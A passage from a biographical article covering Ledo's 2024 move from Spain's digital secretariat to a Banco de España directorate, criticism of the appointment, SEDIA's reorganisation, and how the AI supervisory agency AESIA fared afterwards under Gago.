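The government ended Ledo's term on 24 September 2024. According to Banco de España's *Organisational changes* (2024), the bank's Executive Commission had appointed her a director general on 23 September. The Governing Council ratified the appointment on 24 September, and it took effect the following day.

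Royal Decree 982/2024, which the King signed on 24 September on López's proposal and the BOE published the next day, contains the usual thanks for Ledo's services but gives no reason for her departure. *María González Veracruz y Antonio Hernando, nuevos secretarios de Estado* (2024), the press note issued by the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública on 24 September, does not mention her. The dates make her new job the most likely explanation, but they do not show whether she asked to leave or López wanted someone else, and both may be true.

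*Real Decreto 984/2024, de 24 de septiembre* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2024) appointed González Veracruz. She moved from the Secretariat of State for Telecommunications and Digital Infrastructure, so she already knew the ministry. She has a degree in biochemistry from the University of Murcia and holds a post as a secondary-school physics and chemistry teacher.

González Veracruz also had far more political experience than Ledo, whose CV lists no elected or party office. She had represented the Socialist Party in Murcia's regional parliament and in Congress. She had also served on three of the party's federal executive committees, where her responsibilities included science, innovation and new technologies.

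López brought Antonio Hernando, his deputy in the prime minister's office, into the ministry with him to take over the telecommunications post, much as Escrivá had brought in Ledo, a close colleague, in 2023.

### Director general at the Bank of Spain

Ledo's new post was Director General for Strategy, People and Data. The bank created the directorate for her arrival out of an older one, Services, and moved purchasing, accounting and general services elsewhere. It kept three main areas of work:

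- **Strategy:** planning, the budget, and projects that involve several departments.
- **People:** human resources, including health and safety at work.
- **Data:** three departments that had handled financial reporting, statistics and information systems, plus a Data Office that reports directly to Ledo.

The bank wanted to stop its departments from collecting and storing data separately. Institutions that report to it would have a single channel for requests and submissions, and the bank could combine detailed data from different sources. It mentioned "Big Data" in its announcement but did not list AI among the directorate's tasks.

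Juan Peñalosa became her associate director general. He had worked at the bank for 37 years and run its statistics department since 2012, so he brought the directorate the central-banking experience that Ledo lacked.

AI became more prominent in the bank's strategic plan for 2025–2030. Escrivá presented the plan to a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados on 9 June 2025, after the bank's Governing Council had approved it. He said the bank's technology was badly out of date, and that most comparable central banks had modernised some of these processes fifteen or twenty years earlier. The bank would set up a specialised centre to introduce AI and make data, much of it held in "silos", central to its work. He also wanted to spend more on training, since the bank spent only a fifth as much on it as the European Central Bank did.

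Most of this falls within Ledo's remit, but more than 400 staff had contributed to the plan, so it is not possible to say which of its ideas were hers.

Her online CV at the Banco de España, last updated on 26 September 2024, gives only the year of her appointment. The bank's list of senior managers still had her in the post in March 2026, by then with Helena Tejero as her associate (Banco de España). A copy of her CV from May 2026 also had her in the post (Banco de España).

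The bank reorganised again in July 2026, grouping its work on transparency and public relations under one directorate and its work on payments under another (Banco de España, 2026). It also advertised vacancies for the secretary general and two associate directors general (Banco de España, 2026). Ledo's post was not among them, and her directorate remained on the bank's list of departments. She was probably still in her post in late 2026, but the latest firm evidence is the CV from May.

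### Criticism of Escrivá's appointments

The public criticism was more about Escrivá and his appointments in general than about Ledo. Before the bank announced her appointment, unnamed sources there told Crónica Económica, a business news site, to expect people close to the Socialist Party in four of the six directorates general. But the same sources thought change was necessary because, in their view, the existing directors general dated from the last financial crisis, had failed to foresee it or manage it properly, and had not won their posts on merit.

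At the hearing in June 2025, Pedro Fernández of the far-right party Vox called Escrivá's move from the cabinet to the bank a textbook case of the revolving door. He also accused him of purging independent-minded staff, but one of the departures he cited took place in autumn 2023, a year before Escrivá arrived.

Escrivá answered part of the criticism in his opening speech. He said governors had always, in effect, chosen the bank's directors general, with no selection process or outside competition. He had begun to open the posts to outside candidates and to use panels of specialists to assess them. The bank first invited applications for senior posts in November 2024 and received more than 60, according to Banco de España (2024).

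That reform came two months too late to apply to Ledo. Escrivá, the governor, had employed her as his chief of staff in two ministries, and by his own account of the old system, she joined the bank without an open competition. This is a fair criticism of the procedure, although earlier directors general had arrived in the same way. It doesn't show that she was unsuited to the job, since much of the work was budgets, planning and large internal projects, and she had managed costs and investment at BBVA and headed a government department.

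### SEDIA's reorganisation, November 2024

López and González Veracruz soon changed the department that Ledo had run. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 1185/2024, de 28 de noviembre* (2024) abolished its Directorate General for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence and split the work between two new ones. One deals only with AI, covering legislation, ethics, the application of the AI Act, and programmes to encourage companies to use AI. The other covers digital services, digital rights, skills, start-ups, radio and television.

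Broadcasting was new to SEDIA. The government argued that AI and other technologies were transforming the sector. The data directorate stayed as it was.

In exchange, SEDIA lost responsibility for cybersecurity and the institute INCIBE to the telecommunications secretariat, on the grounds that the security of networks and that of other digital systems had become hard to separate. Red.es and AESIA remained attached to SEDIA. Ledo, who had left two months earlier, had spoken more about cybersecurity than about any other risk of AI.

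### AESIA after Ledo

AESIA opened its offices in A Coruña in February 2025, eight months after Belda's appointment. The AI Act's bans took effect the same month. By then, González Veracruz had succeeded Ledo as the agency's president.

The Act's rules on penalties took effect on 2 August 2025. They allow fines for banned practices of up to 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country has to set its own fines in national law. AESIA could therefore cite the European penalties from that date, while Spain was still preparing the law on how to apply them.

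Alberto Gago replaced Belda as director in December 2025. On 30 April 2026 he described the agency's progress to a committee of the Congreso de los Diputados. The Popular Party had been asking for such a hearing since June 2024, the month Ledo proposed Belda.

By then AESIA had almost forty staff, including engineers, philosophers and linguists, and was recruiting nineteen more. Juan Luis Pedreño of the Popular Party replied that the original plan had been for eighty, so the agency would still be about a quarter short. He added that three months earlier its website had almost nothing on it. Gago said the agency had answered more than 700 questions from companies and the public in a year and taken part in more than twenty working groups of the European AI Office.

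Gago said that AESIA had found no banned practices in Spain and that this meant companies were obeying the law. That doesn't follow, because the agency looks for breaches by reading the queries it receives, following the news and investigating systems that organisations announce, and a company that quietly used a banned system could escape all three. Andala Ubbi, a deputy from the left-wing alliance Sumar, had asked how Gago could be so categorical.

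AESIA was also running technical tests on Grok, the family of AI models on the social network X, and working with Spain's Women's Institute to study how women and girls are treated there. Gago planned to send the test results to the European Commission as evidence for its own investigations. This role is more limited than the one Ledo described in 2024, when she spoke of validating models before they reached the market.

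She had given ALIA as her example of such a model. Gago reported that it was now freely available as open source, but he did not mention any evaluation of it by AESIA. Pedreño asked him how the agency made sure that ALIA's training material complied with copyright, and asked again in the second round of questions. Gago did not answer either time.

Gago launched the think tank that the AI Strategy 2024 had promised and that Ledo had presented as one of AESIA's four roles. It started work on 9 April 2026, nearly two years after the strategy's approval, with the first meeting of its advisory committee of unpaid experts. Its first subjects were disinformation and the gender gap, with the labour market and the protection of children to follow.

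Gago also described AESIA's sandbox, a test environment for AI systems, as the first of its kind in the EU. AESIA had published sixteen guides to the AI Act, in Spanish and English, so that companies outside the sandbox could use them. The sandbox ended in June 2026.

Gago ended his main reply by arguing, as Ledo had in *BIT*, that a country does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. Vox's spokesman agreed, provided that the regulation was good.

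### The AI bill and the European timetable

The bill before the committee that day dealt with digital services and the media, and Gago told the deputies that it gave AESIA no powers. The separate bill on AI governance, which the government first drafted in March 2025, followed in May 2026, about twenty months after Ledo left the ministry.

Under the AI Act's original timetable, most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. At the April hearing, Pedreño said the European Parliament's recent decisions pointed to a delay, and he asked how far Spain had got in applying the Act.

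The EU institutions were also negotiating two new bans, one on AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and one on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Parliament had approved its text on 26 March 2026. Gago called Spain the main promoter of the bans within the Council.
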